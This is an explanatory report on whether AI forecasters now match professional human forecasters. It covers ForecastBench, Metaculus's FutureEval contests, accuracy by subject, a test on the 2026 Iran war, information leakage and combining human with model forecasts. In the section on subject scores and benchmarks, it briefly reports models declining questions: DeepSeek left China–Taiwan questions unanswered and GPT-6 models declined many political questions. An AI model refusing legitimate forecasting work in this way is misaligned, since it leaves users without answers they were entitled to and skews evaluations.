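Good Judgment's main complaint is that AI developers have had two years to improve their systems while the human score has not changed. It also thinks the 2024 round never measured the superforecasters at their best. In July it described them as having worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", and in April it had said that they didn't work in teams. The April claim is inaccurate, because the second half of the nine days included a group stage. But the 2024 process was much less intensive than the company's paid work, which typically puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question, combines their answers with a formula, has colleagues challenge the reasoning and revises the forecast as news arrives. In the tournament experiments of 2011 to 2013, people in teams forecast more accurately than people working alone, so the superforecasters would probably have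 scored better under the company's usual process.

ForecastBench also takes only a single forecast from AI systems, although they could revise their answers every hour at little cost. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it set one model against the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. That objection was reasonable in 2025, but Cassi's system now combines several models, so its forecasts are somewhat like a crowd's.

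The company has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, which probably influenced which weaknesses it looked for. Its objections should still be judged on their merits, and the institute had already published the most important one, that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time". The forecaster Robert de Neufville has the opposite interest, since he works with an AI forecasting company. He wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks they are close.

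Good Judgment also objects that the dataset questions are no longer a surprise. The superforecasters saw the question templates for the first time in 2024, and developers have since been able to prepare for them. The outcomes are still unknown when the systems answer, so a system that has learned to forecast monthly riots from past riots really can forecast them. But developers may have gained skill at only a few dozen kinds of question, which would help a ministry only when its question was of one of those kinds. The institute promised new dataset questions for autumn 2026.

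The little recent evidence on superforecasters suggests that they have kept their edge over markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, as of the day before the American midterm elections in November 2026, their forecasts for 16 Senate races had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket, counting one undecided race as a Democratic win. The lead of 0.015 is close to the 0.017 by which the 2024 panel beat the market on ForecastBench. But Senate races on one night tend to go the same way, so these 16 amount to far fewer independent tests, and the comparison included no AI system. Where organisers do collect fresh human forecasts, the contest between humans and AI is also close. Metaculus's Pro forecasters led a team of bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, according to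 Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

Along with the new dataset questions, the institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. People and current AI systems would answer the same questions on the same dates, as in 2024, so comparing them would no longer depend on a chain of older models. No results had appeared by early December. On 19 November the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and for ForecastBench he still relied on the July announcement. Good Judgment expects another single round to "merely reset the clock", because the human score would start going out of date again the next day. It would prefer a continuous contest in which both sides revise their forecasts and real decision-makers choose the questions.

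## Live contests between AI systems and professional forecasters

Metaculus, a source of ForecastBench's market questions, already runs something close to the recurring contest that Good Judgment wants. Since the third quarter of 2024, the series, now called FutureEval, has matched a team of AI bots against a team of Metaculus's Pro forecasters, whom it pays to forecast because of their strong records on its site. The Pros are a different group from the superforecasters. Both teams answer the same questions in the same week, which avoids comparing current systems with human forecasts from 2024. The Pros led by a wide margin in the first half of 2025 and by almost nothing in the two seasons of 2026.

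### How a season works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 contest in detail. Between 7 January and 15 April, Metaculus released a question every two hours, day and night, and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. The contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. One question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another was whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May.

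People can't keep to that timetable, so Metaculus gave ten Pros about a third of the questions, chosen more or less at random, and three days to forecast each one. The bots got their 90 minutes at the end of those three days. The Pros could read one another's forecasts and argue in the comments, but Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. This kept bots from doing well by copying the Pros, as a ForecastBench entry can by copying the market price.

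Metaculus ranked all the bots on the 198 scored questions that the Pros didn't answer, then scored the top ten as a team on the 99 questions that both sides answered, so no bot could join the team through lucky answers to those 99. It combined each team's forecasts in the same way, using the median for Yes/No questions. The 2015 comparison of volunteers with intelligence analysts had neither safeguard.

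The conditions still differ in ways that mostly favour the Pros, who get 48 times as long as the bots, can discuss the question, and can use AI themselves. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a May review of its own research, notes that Pros use language models and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. FutureEval is therefore better understood as a contest between AI working alone and people who may have AI's help. That comparison is useful to a ministry because its own analysts will have AI tools too.

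### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

All of Metaculus's scores build on the log score. To rank bots against each other it uses the peer score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. Suppose three bots gave an attack these probabilities, and the attack happened:

| Bot | Probability given to the attack | Log score | Peer score |
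|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | −1.61 | −90 |
| B | 40% | −0.92 | +14 |
| C | 60% | −0.51 | +75 |

Peer scores on a question add up to zero, apart from rounding, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's score. But the same forecast earns less against strong rivals than against weak ones. FutureEval uses the "spot" version, which counts only the forecast in place when the question closes.

The head-to-head score is a peer score with two participants, the bot team and the Pro team:

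head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are those given to the outcome that occurred. If the bots put the chance that the neighbour attacks at 30% and the Pros put it at 40%, an attack gives the bots a score of 100 × ln(0.3/0.4) = −29. If there is no attack, the probabilities are 70% and 60%, and the bots score +15. The rule is proper, like the log score itself, because the bots can't change the Pros' forecast.

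Small head-to-head scores are roughly percentage differences in probability. A score of −1.25 means that, on average, the Pros gave the actual outcome about 1.3% more probability than the bots did, in relative terms. If the bots gave it 60%, the Pros would have given it 60.8% at that score and 73% at a score of −20.

### From a 20-point gap to a quarter of a point

The table shows the results so far from the bots' side.

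| Season | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval | Extra probability the Pros gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 12% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 0.3% |

For the first four seasons the bots showed no improvement relative to the Pros, which surprised Metaculus. In its May 2026 review, Metaculus still said that bots might soon match an individual Pro but not a team, and it projected that simple bots with a single prompt would overtake the Pros around June 2027. The spring results, published in September, overturned the first judgment. The jump from −20.0 to −1.25 is about four times its standard error, so luck with the questions is very unlikely to explain it.

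Wilson published the summer results on 1 December 2026, with a p-value of 0.935 for the gap between the teams and 0.784 for the change since spring. The summer interval in the table is calculated from the first p-value. The summer gap is closer to zero than the spring gap, but its interval is wider, so the summer results are weaker evidence that the teams are evenly matched.

A single question can change results this close. In the May review, Metaculus describes a bot that lost 80 points on one question, a loss its developer traced to a mix-up of units. Over 99 questions, a loss of that size lowers the average by 0.8 points, three times the summer gap. Taking the median of ten bots gives some protection against such errors.

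The spring average also doesn't show how the wins were distributed. The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. That can happen when one side makes more extreme forecasts. Suppose the Pros put the chance of an attack at 5%, the bots put it at 10%, and the truth is about 7%. The Pros will beat the bots by 5 points roughly 93 times in 100 and lose by 69 points the other seven times, so their average scores will be about equal. A government that cared mainly about surprise attacks would give more weight to the seven cases in which an attack happened.

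Results also varied by question type. The bots scored −2.51 on the 63 Yes/No questions, twice the overall gap, and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions. They beat the Pros by 3.47 on questions with a numerical answer, such as the price of petrol. Part of that lead may come from the answer format, because forecasters submit a curve of probabilities, which a bot can shape precisely in code but a Pro has to adjust on a screen. Some developers had their bots put sharp spikes on the whole numbers when only whole numbers were possible, and Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices them. The samples are too small to establish a difference between question types, but the question in the warning case is a Yes/No question.

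Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer, four Pros did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because, with so many individuals in one table, some rank too high or too low by chance.

### How many questions it would take

To say whether the Pros are really 1.25 points better, one has to know how large a sample would reveal such a gap. The statistical power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The spring interval contains what the calculation needs. It extends 3.62 points either side of −1.25, and for 99 questions a 95% interval is about 1.98 standard errors either side, so

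standard error = 3.62 / 1.984 = 1.824

spread per question = 1.824 × √99 ≈ 18.15

The spread is the standard deviation of the head-to-head score from one question to the next. It is about fifteen times the gap that the test is trying to find. The number of questions needed is

((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must be from zero to be significant at the usual level, and the 0.84 is the extra distance needed for an 80% chance of getting such a result. At 99 questions a season, 1,650 questions would take about 17 seasons. The main tournament repeats every four months, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), so the test would take more than five years, and developers would have replaced every bot in the original team by then.

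A single season like spring had only about a 10% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points, though it would reliably have detected a gap of about five. If the summer season had roughly as many shared questions as spring, its spread was about 32 points, and the same calculation gives about 5,000 questions.

Human forecasts are the scarce resource, as on ForecastBench. Metaculus could ask a larger panel of Pros to answer more questions each season, with fewer Pros on each. The human team would be weaker on any one question, but Metaculus could measure the gap between Pros and AI systems much faster.

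### Why ten bots beat 274

Combining forecasts made the Good Judgment Project's volunteers much more accurate, but FutureEval suggests a limit to how many AI systems a ministry should consult. Metaculus tested bot teams of different sizes on the spring questions, adding bots in order of their rank on a separate set of questions. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, with too much noise to tell which size was best. Beyond ten, the score got worse until it levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, slightly worse than the top ten scored in 2024.

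Much of this comes from using the median. With ten good bots, the median is at or near a good bot's forecast, but with 274, mediocre bots make the middle forecasts, and a plain median gives them as much weight as the best. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by giving more weight to forecasters with better records.

Bots are also more alike than people. Of the ten highest-ranked developers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, nine used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for their final forecasts. Bots that share a model may make the same mistake about the same news story, and averaging their forecasts doesn't correct a shared error. The developer of nostreambot, a member of the spring team, added xAI's Grok to the bot's mix of models because Grok's errors overlapped less with those of the others.

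The bots that caught up with the Pros are also more elaborate than a chat model given a question. Metaculus enters dozens of simple bots of its own, each of which gives a model a news summary and a 30-line prompt, then combines five answers. One of these came first in the first quarter of 2025 and another came second in the next. In spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173. Metaculus's May review estimates that a good forecasting program wrapped around a model, with its own searches and checks, improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. A ministry whose staff put questions to a general-purpose chat tool has, at best, something closer to the 18th-placed bot, so the narrow gap between the leading bots and the Pros doesn't apply to it.

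### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, three times a year. Metaculus (2026) describes the current edition as a competition for "forecasters new and experienced", with new questions every week and $5,000 in prizes. Bots may enter but can't win the prizes (Metaculus, 2026). In September 2026 an AI finished first for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

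The result is weaker evidence than the score of −0.26, though it made a better headline. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes led the person in second place by 661 points to 621. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a Cup has about fifty questions. Even the two closely matched teams in FutureEval's spring season differed by about 18 points on a typical question, which adds up to a random difference of roughly 130 points over fifty questions. The top five were all within that distance of one another. Alexander also observes that luck plays a large part and that few top-ten finishers repeat the result, although in November he cited the Cup in AI's favour.

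Ranks in an open contest can also overstate a bot's skill, because bots keep answering questions after many people lose interest. The Cup ranks entrants by the sum of their scores, so someone who answers only a few questions has little chance of finishing high. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and among them the bot was still 33rd, in the bottom half.

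Entrants can also learn from each other, because Metaculus publishes a contest's combined forecast after an initial hidden period. A bot or a person can do respectably by following it. In FutureEval, the bots cannot follow the Pros' forecasts in this way. De Neufville, whose AI company came third in the spring Cup, calls these results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

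Unlike FutureEval, which scores forecasts at a single moment, the Cup averages each forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, so it rewards entrants who forecast early and update as news arrives. Ministers watching troops gather on a border for 90 days need an estimate that somebody keeps current, and a bot that checks the news every hour would have an advantage there. Metaculus could measure that advantage properly by having its Pros and its best bots update the same questions for a month, with neither side seeing the other's forecasts.

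### What "no significant difference" allows a ministry to conclude

A ministry can stop assuming that the best human forecasters are far ahead of AI systems. The precision-weighted average of the two 2026 seasons puts the Pros about one point ahead, with a 95% interval from about four points ahead to two points behind. That rules out both a Pro lead like the one in 2025 and a large lead for the bots. It fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding of likely parity on ForecastBench, which used different questions and different people.

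The ministry can't conclude that the two sides are equal. Metaculus warns that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". Whether it is close enough to a tie depends, as on ForecastBench, on a limit on the difference set in advance. The whole spring interval falls just within a limit of five points, but the result is inconclusive with a limit of three. Taken alone, the summer result is inconclusive even with a limit of five.

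A gap of one or two points would make little noticeable difference to most decisions. If the Pros put the chance of attack at 40% and the bots put it at 39%, ministers would issue the same warning. Speed could matter much more, since the bots answer in 90 minutes and the Pros take up to three days. If accuracy is nearly equal, a ministry could reasonably use bots for the hundreds of routine questions that no panel of people would have time for.

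Two teams with equal average scores can still give different answers. A spread of 18 points per question is the difference between giving 60% and 50% to what happened. On any particular question, the ministry's choice of team can matter a good deal, and the season's result doesn't show which team will be right. The ministry could ask both and average the two probabilities. Under the log score, that average never scores worse than the mean of the two separate scores, though with a spread of this size the guaranteed gain is only about 0.4 points a question.

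The team's record also covers subjects ranging from petrol prices and car deliveries to elections. Even if the true average gap between the bots and the Pros were zero, the bots could be better on prices and worse on wars, and a foreign ministry would be relying on them for forecasts about wars.

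## How well models forecast wars, sanctions and diplomacy

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the fifth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the institute summarised respondents' comments by writing that many think AI excels on weather, sport and financial data but "struggles with geopolitical judgment where data is sparse and context-dependent".

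Good Judgment has a commercial reason to draw attention to that passage, although the institute wrote it. The panel's opinions also need checking because some have held up poorly. Its median superforecaster expected AI to pass the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, and its median expert by 2030. The institute announced likely parity five months after the survey came out.

### Scores by subject

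A few researchers have published models' scores by subject, and their results give the panel only partial support.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models news summaries and 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. In the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models did better on politics than on economics. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics, with more than 80 questions in each. But the study had no separate category for foreign affairs, and its politics questions included the date of a debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump and the candidates' popularity. DeepSeek's two models also left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered, and a ministry in Asia might care more about those questions than about any average. Lu attributes the missing answers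 to censorship in DeepSeek's own service.

The panel's claim is about AI compared with people, so testing it requires human scores on the same subjects. Lu reports scores for Metaculus's Pro forecasters, who also did better on politics than on economics, so the political questions may have been easier. Lu concludes that these experts were far ahead overall, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against o3's 0.1352 (lower is better). However, the experts' figure is a median, while o3's is a mean. A forecaster who is usually confident and right but occasionally badly wrong has a tiny median and a much larger mean. The experts' mean was 0.157, on 157 of the questions, so the comparison does not establish a human lead.

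Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, scored geopolitics separately. They used 150 questions from prediction platforms, covering January to July 2025 and split equally among six subjects. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered each question twice, once from memory and once with up to ten news excerpts. The table gives the share of correct Yes/No answers, averaged over the four models.

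| Subject (25 questions each) | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

The models did best on geopolitics by a wide margin, and when they had no news, they did worst on finance, where data are plentiful. The panel expected nearly the reverse. But 25 questions are very few, and a forecaster can get a high percentage right on questions about dramatic events by predicting that nothing will happen. In a set of 300 Polymarket questions from March 2026, on many topics, only 22% resolved Yes, so always answering No would have been right 78% of the time.

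Claude's Brier score of 0.12 and GPT-5's 0.14 on the geopolitical questions are good, and they are each model's best result on any subject. GPT-4.1's published score of 0.40 can't be right. It answered 22 of the 25 questions correctly. A correct answer scores at most 0.25 if the probability agrees with it, and a wrong one scores at most 1, so the average could not exceed (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/25 = 0.34. The prompt asked for an answer and a "confidence", and some replies seem to have given confidence in the answer, which was then scored as the probability of Yes. A confident, correct No would then have counted as a serious error.

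In the newest breakdown by subject, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026. Searching for information raised the models' average Brier Index in eight of nine subjects but lowered it by 0.7 of a point in geopolitics. With only 15 geopolitical questions, that drop is indistinguishable from no effect. Across all subjects, searching raised the index by 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that most coverage before a political event is commentary and competing predictions, whereas a central bank publishes its votes and guidance.

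News can make a model's forecasts worse. Karkar and Chopra describe a question about whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model correctly answered No, but it switched to Yes when given headlines from late April and May that called such a rise likely. Models that overreact to threats would be a problem for a ministry following a sanctions dispute, because governments often make threats and carry out only some of them.

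### Eight days of the 2026 Middle East war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back the same day. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the start of this war to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5. The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, including Iran's retaliation, Qatar's halt to gas production and the naming of a new supreme leader. For each moment they wrote three to five questions whose answers could later be checked, 42 in all. They chose the moments and questions partly by interviewing five people living in the region.

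The models could not search for information. For each question, they all received the same bundle of news from 12 outlets, including Reuters, Al Jazeera and Fox News, which was supposed to contain nothing published after the chosen moment. The number of available articles grew from 158 to 1,787, and the researchers dropped the oldest once the bundle reached 480,000 characters. Each model analysed the situation and then gave a probability. An event counted as Yes if it had happened by mid-March, when the study was written, so every event had at least a week to occur.

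Li and colleagues scored each forecast as one minus its distance from the outcome, so always answering 50% would earn 0.5. This is the unsquared rule, which rewards exaggeration. GPT-5.4 came last with 0.63, against 0.75 for the leaders, but Li and colleagues caution that some of the gap reflects how close each model's estimates are to 0% or 100%. The last column gives a Brier score for the average of the five models' forecasts, calculated from the question-by-question results that Li and colleagues published.

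| Theme | Questions | Published score (higher is better) | Brier score of the averaged forecast (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Spread to other countries and nuclear risk | 13 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Oil, gas and shipping | 9 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Iran's leadership and diplomacy | 7 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| All | 42 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

The models' averaged forecast was on the right side of 50% for 35 of the 42 questions. On 27 February, the day before the attack, all five models put the chance of direct American strikes on Iran at between 75% and 90%. They predicted Iranian retaliation, mainly against military bases, and trouble for shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. When bombs damaged the nuclear site at Natanz, they put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used at between 3% and 15%.

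All seven misses concerned what governments or international bodies would decide:

- whether Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force
- whether it would send ground troops
- whether several countries would begin ground operations
- whether Iran would increase its support for Hezbollah
- whether Iran would abandon its non-proliferation commitments
- whether an international force would escort merchant ships
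- whether the EU or the UN would push for negotiations

Of the seven questions, the models did worst on the one about non-proliferation. On average they gave Iran an 82% chance of withdrawing, but it had not withdrawn by mid-March. This error accounts for about a third of the total Brier penalty in its theme. Claude's forecast works out at 66%, although Claude called a formal withdrawal unlikely in its reply. It may have counted lesser steps, since the question did not define withdrawing from commitments.

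Li and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on political ones. The list of misses fits that conclusion, as does the models' worst result in the economic theme, which was on the question about naval escorts. But the models' Brier scores were almost the same for the outbreak of the war as for oil and gas, and the 13 questions on the outbreak were largely about whether governments would use force. The models seem to have done well when a government had already moved its forces or announced what it would do, and badly when it had to take a new step or reach agreement with others. A foreign ministry needs help with both kinds of question, but it can often anticipate the first kind without a model.

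The models' forecasts were also inconsistent. On 27 February, the eve of the attack, GPT-5.4 put the chance of American strikes at 75% and, in answer to a separate question, the chance that Washington would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action at 60%. These outcomes are nearly opposites, yet all five models gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. A minister who asked GPT-5.4 only about diplomacy would have concluded that force was the less likely course.

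At each of the 11 moments the models also answered five broader questions, which Li and colleagues did not score because the war was still going on. No model ever forecast a world war. Before the strikes, all of them expected a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. By 6 March most expected several more weeks of fighting, then an informal pause, with any lasting agreement coming much later.

The results on 42 questions about one war are encouraging, but the study didn't compare the models' forecasts with those of superforecasters or regional experts, or with market prices. Someone who read the same newspapers might have done as well. Higher gas prices and evacuations of foreign citizens were easy to predict once missile strikes had begun.

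### How the answers leak into tests on past crises

Li and colleagues chose this war because it began after the models' training had ended, but later information still seems to have reached at least one of them. One question, dated 28 February, asked whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes. Claude's reply mentions that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader, which the study's own timeline dates to 3 March. It also cites Iranian missile attacks on American bases as already reported, which settles the question. Claude answered 95%, while the other four models gave between 80% and 90%. The later information may have got through because news sites update articles without changing the original date, so a page dated February can contain news from March.

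Older crises are worse tests, because their outcomes are in the training data. A model that has read hundreds of accounts of the Cuban missile crisis can't show whether it would have foreseen Khrushchev's retreat. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Zehan Li, Yuxuan Wang and colleagues report that asking models to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably reproduce real ignorance. This is unsurprising, since the instruction doesn't remove what the model learned in training. People have the same difficulty, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that those who know how something ended overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias.

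Researchers can limit their tests to events after a model's training cutoff, but developers don't always publish that date. Wang and colleagues had to estimate it for several of their models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues criticize overreliance on stated cutoffs, along with unreliable news retrieval and what they call logical leakage.

Logical leakage comes from the choice of questions and would occur even if the model knew nothing about later events. Suppose a researcher in December 2026 collects only questions that have already been settled. "Will the neighbour attack before 2030?" can be in that collection only if the neighbour has attacked, because otherwise the question would still be open. A model could work out the answer from the question's inclusion. Li and colleagues' questions may have a milder form of this fault, because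 people who had already lived through the first days of the war helped choose the questions about those days.

Search adds another source of leaks. Karkar and Chopra limited their search service to articles published before each question was created, but still had to remove some newer ones. An article with the right date may have been edited since. Even the order of the results can reveal the answer, because a search engine today ranks pages higher if later events made them important. For example, if the top result for a border that was quiet in January is an obscure article about one village, something probably happened there in February.

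Wang and colleagues built their October 2026 benchmark to close these gaps. Its main source is an archive of about 20.1 million English-language news pages captured before 1 July 2026 and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood then. The archive's search engine ranks pages using only that older material. The models can also search the live web, but a separate language model first checks each page for later information. The checking model isn't given the question or its answer, so it can't select pages for pointing towards the right outcome. It withheld 16% of the pages it reviewed. When the researchers rechecked 3,087 pages more thoroughly, they found 14 that it had wrongly let through.

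Two results suggest that the method works. Without search, the best model's Brier Index was 55, only five points above the score for always answering 50%, so the models don't appear to have learned the outcomes in training. Searching the archive alone, which can't contain later news, produced about four-fifths of the improvement from the full search.

The geopolitical questions are the least protected against hindsight in the benchmark. AI agents wrote them while searching the open web, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions, which could have affected the events they chose and the wording. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol also declined more than 20 questions in some runs, most of them political, and the benchmark scored them only on the questions they answered. Any such test also works only for a limited time, because future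 models will train on the news of July 2026.

A ministry can avoid most of these problems by saving its adviser's forecasts during a crisis, along with the date and the documents the adviser used. This takes longer than a backtest and covers only the crises that happen in the meantime, but later news cannot influence the forecasts.

### People and models together

A ministry that uses an AI adviser will keep its own analysts, so it also needs to know whether the two together forecast better than either alone. IARPA ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition on this question some years after the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the answers that 111 people and a statistical time-series model gave to 52 of the competition's geopolitical questions. It also reanalysed the answers that 500 members of the public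 and a language model gave to 422 ForecastBench questions.

In their method, one person and the machine each answer Yes or No. If the two agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This beat a majority vote of three people on both sets of questions, and on the competition data it also needed 28% fewer human judgments. But it did worse than the machine alone on both sets, as it did in the four other fields they examined, which included skin cancer diagnosis.

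The arithmetic explains why. Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the machine is right, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. The combination is right if both are right at the start, or if one of them is right and the second person sides with that one:

accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

If each person is right 70% of the time, a three-person majority is right 78.4% of the time, and the combination does as follows:

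| Machine's accuracy | Combination's accuracy | What the combination beats |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 76.3% | The machine only |
| 75% | 80.5% | The machine and the majority |
| 90% | 86.8% | The majority only |

The procedure overrules the machine only when two people agree on a different answer, so it improves on the machine only if two people who agree are more reliable than the machine is. Two independent people who are each right 70% of the time are right in 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of the cases where they agree, so the procedure does worse than a machine that is right more often than that. In the competition data, people's answers resembled each other's far more than they resembled the machine's. When people make the same mistakes, a second person's agreement adds little, and a machine can outperform the procedure with an accuracy well below 84%.

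A Yes/No procedure also discards information that ministers need. In the warning case, a 20% chance of attack and a 40% chance both become No. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined probabilities instead. For 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, they added forecasts from four freely available models, the largest of them gpt-oss-120b, without search. On its own, the best of these models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Yet the combination was 3.4% better than the existing forecasts, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%.

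A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one if its disagreements tend to point towards the truth. With g for the existing forecast, m now for the model's forecast and o for the outcome, the combination is

g + λ(m − g)

and the best weight λ, judged on past questions, is

λ = − average of (m − g)(g − o) / average of (m − g)²

Suppose that whenever the model's forecast was ten percentage points below that of a ministry's analysts, the analysts were two points too high on average. Then λ is (0.10 × 0.02)/0.10² = 0.2. If the analysts now say 40% and the model says 30%, the ministry should move a fifth of the way toward the model and use 38%. If the analysts had not been too high on average in those cases, λ would be zero, and the ministry should keep their forecast however far the model's was from it.

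Tiwari and colleagues don't report results by topic, but some of their question sources come close to foreign policy. On 601 questions from INFER, a crowd-forecasting platform that concentrates on policy, the combination lowered the Brier score from 0.072 to 0.067. On 72 questions about conflict data from ACLED, it lowered the score from 0.155 to 0.149, but the sample is too small to prove much. On Polymarket the gain was close to zero. The models' weight in the combination fell as more people took part, from 0.20 on the least popular quarter of market and crowd questions to 0.03 on the most popular. Models may therefore add most on questions that only a handful of analysts are working on, as in the warning case.

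These forecasts were also backtests, which carry a risk of leakage. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,173 later questions, the gain was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. Their models were also much weaker than the systems that now lead the tournaments, and those systems might deserve a larger weight.

Combining the models' forecasts with the existing forecast helped about half as much when the researchers showed the models the existing forecast first. A ministry should therefore ask its AI adviser for a probability before showing it what the analysts think, and the analysts should write down their own probabilities before reading the adviser's.

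## Resolution criteria, question choice and rare events

The researchers who ran these tests picked geopolitical questions that an event would settle by a known date, whereas ministers pick their questions for other reasons. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that policymakers really care about the stability of the eurozone, Putin's intentions, and the robustness of the Chinese economy and political system. He added, "Those are not questions you can enter into forecasting tournaments." He called this a trade-off between rigor and relevance, and repeated a critic's comparison with the drunkard who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there.

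### Three ways to ask whether an alliance is weakening

Suppose the government in the warning case belongs to a military alliance, and a minister asks the AI adviser, "Is the alliance weakening?" No single event would make the answer yes. To score the adviser, an official has to replace the question with another, such as one of these three, each with a deadline at the end of 2027.

| Question that an event can settle | What it loses |
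|---|---|
| Will any member give formal notice that it is leaving? | Nearly all the ways in which alliances weaken. France left NATO's military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance. |
| Will at least half the members meet the alliance's spending target, according to its own figures? | The direction of the evidence. Members may spend more because they no longer trust their allies to defend them. |
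| Will most of a named panel of 20 specialists say the alliance is weaker than it was a year earlier? | Independence from expert opinion. The adviser could predict the panel perfectly while the panel was wrong. |

The first question is the easiest to settle and the least useful, since the answer will almost certainly be No. The third is closest to what the minister asked. Tetlock credits the idea behind it to Drazen Prelec of MIT, who proposed it for cases with no agreed definition. But it relies on the unchecked expert judgment that tournaments were supposed to replace. None of the three covers the conditional question the minister most wants answered, which is whether the allies would fight if the neighbour attacked.

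People also tend to replace a narrow question with the broad one they care about. Tetlock recalls asking forecasters whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat. Some read this as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered No. The teams did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways. A minister who hears that there is a 2% chance of any member leaving an alliance could make the same mistake by concluding that the alliance is healthy.

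### Clusters of small questions

Tetlock's remedy is to break a broad question into a cluster of small ones, an approach he and Scoblic later combined with scenarios. No event can settle whether China is becoming more aggressive, so forecasters answer questions that events can settle, such as whether its navy will obstruct American ships in part of the western Pacific, whether it will clash with Japan around disputed islands, and how much it will spend on defence. Good Judgment builds such clusters for its clients, according to Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*.

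Margaret Levi, a political scientist in Tetlock's audience, objected that each Chinese move might be a brief response to something particular, and that any number of them might not add up to a more aggressive country. Tetlock conceded that they might not, but said the answers would still shift the debate toward one side or the other.

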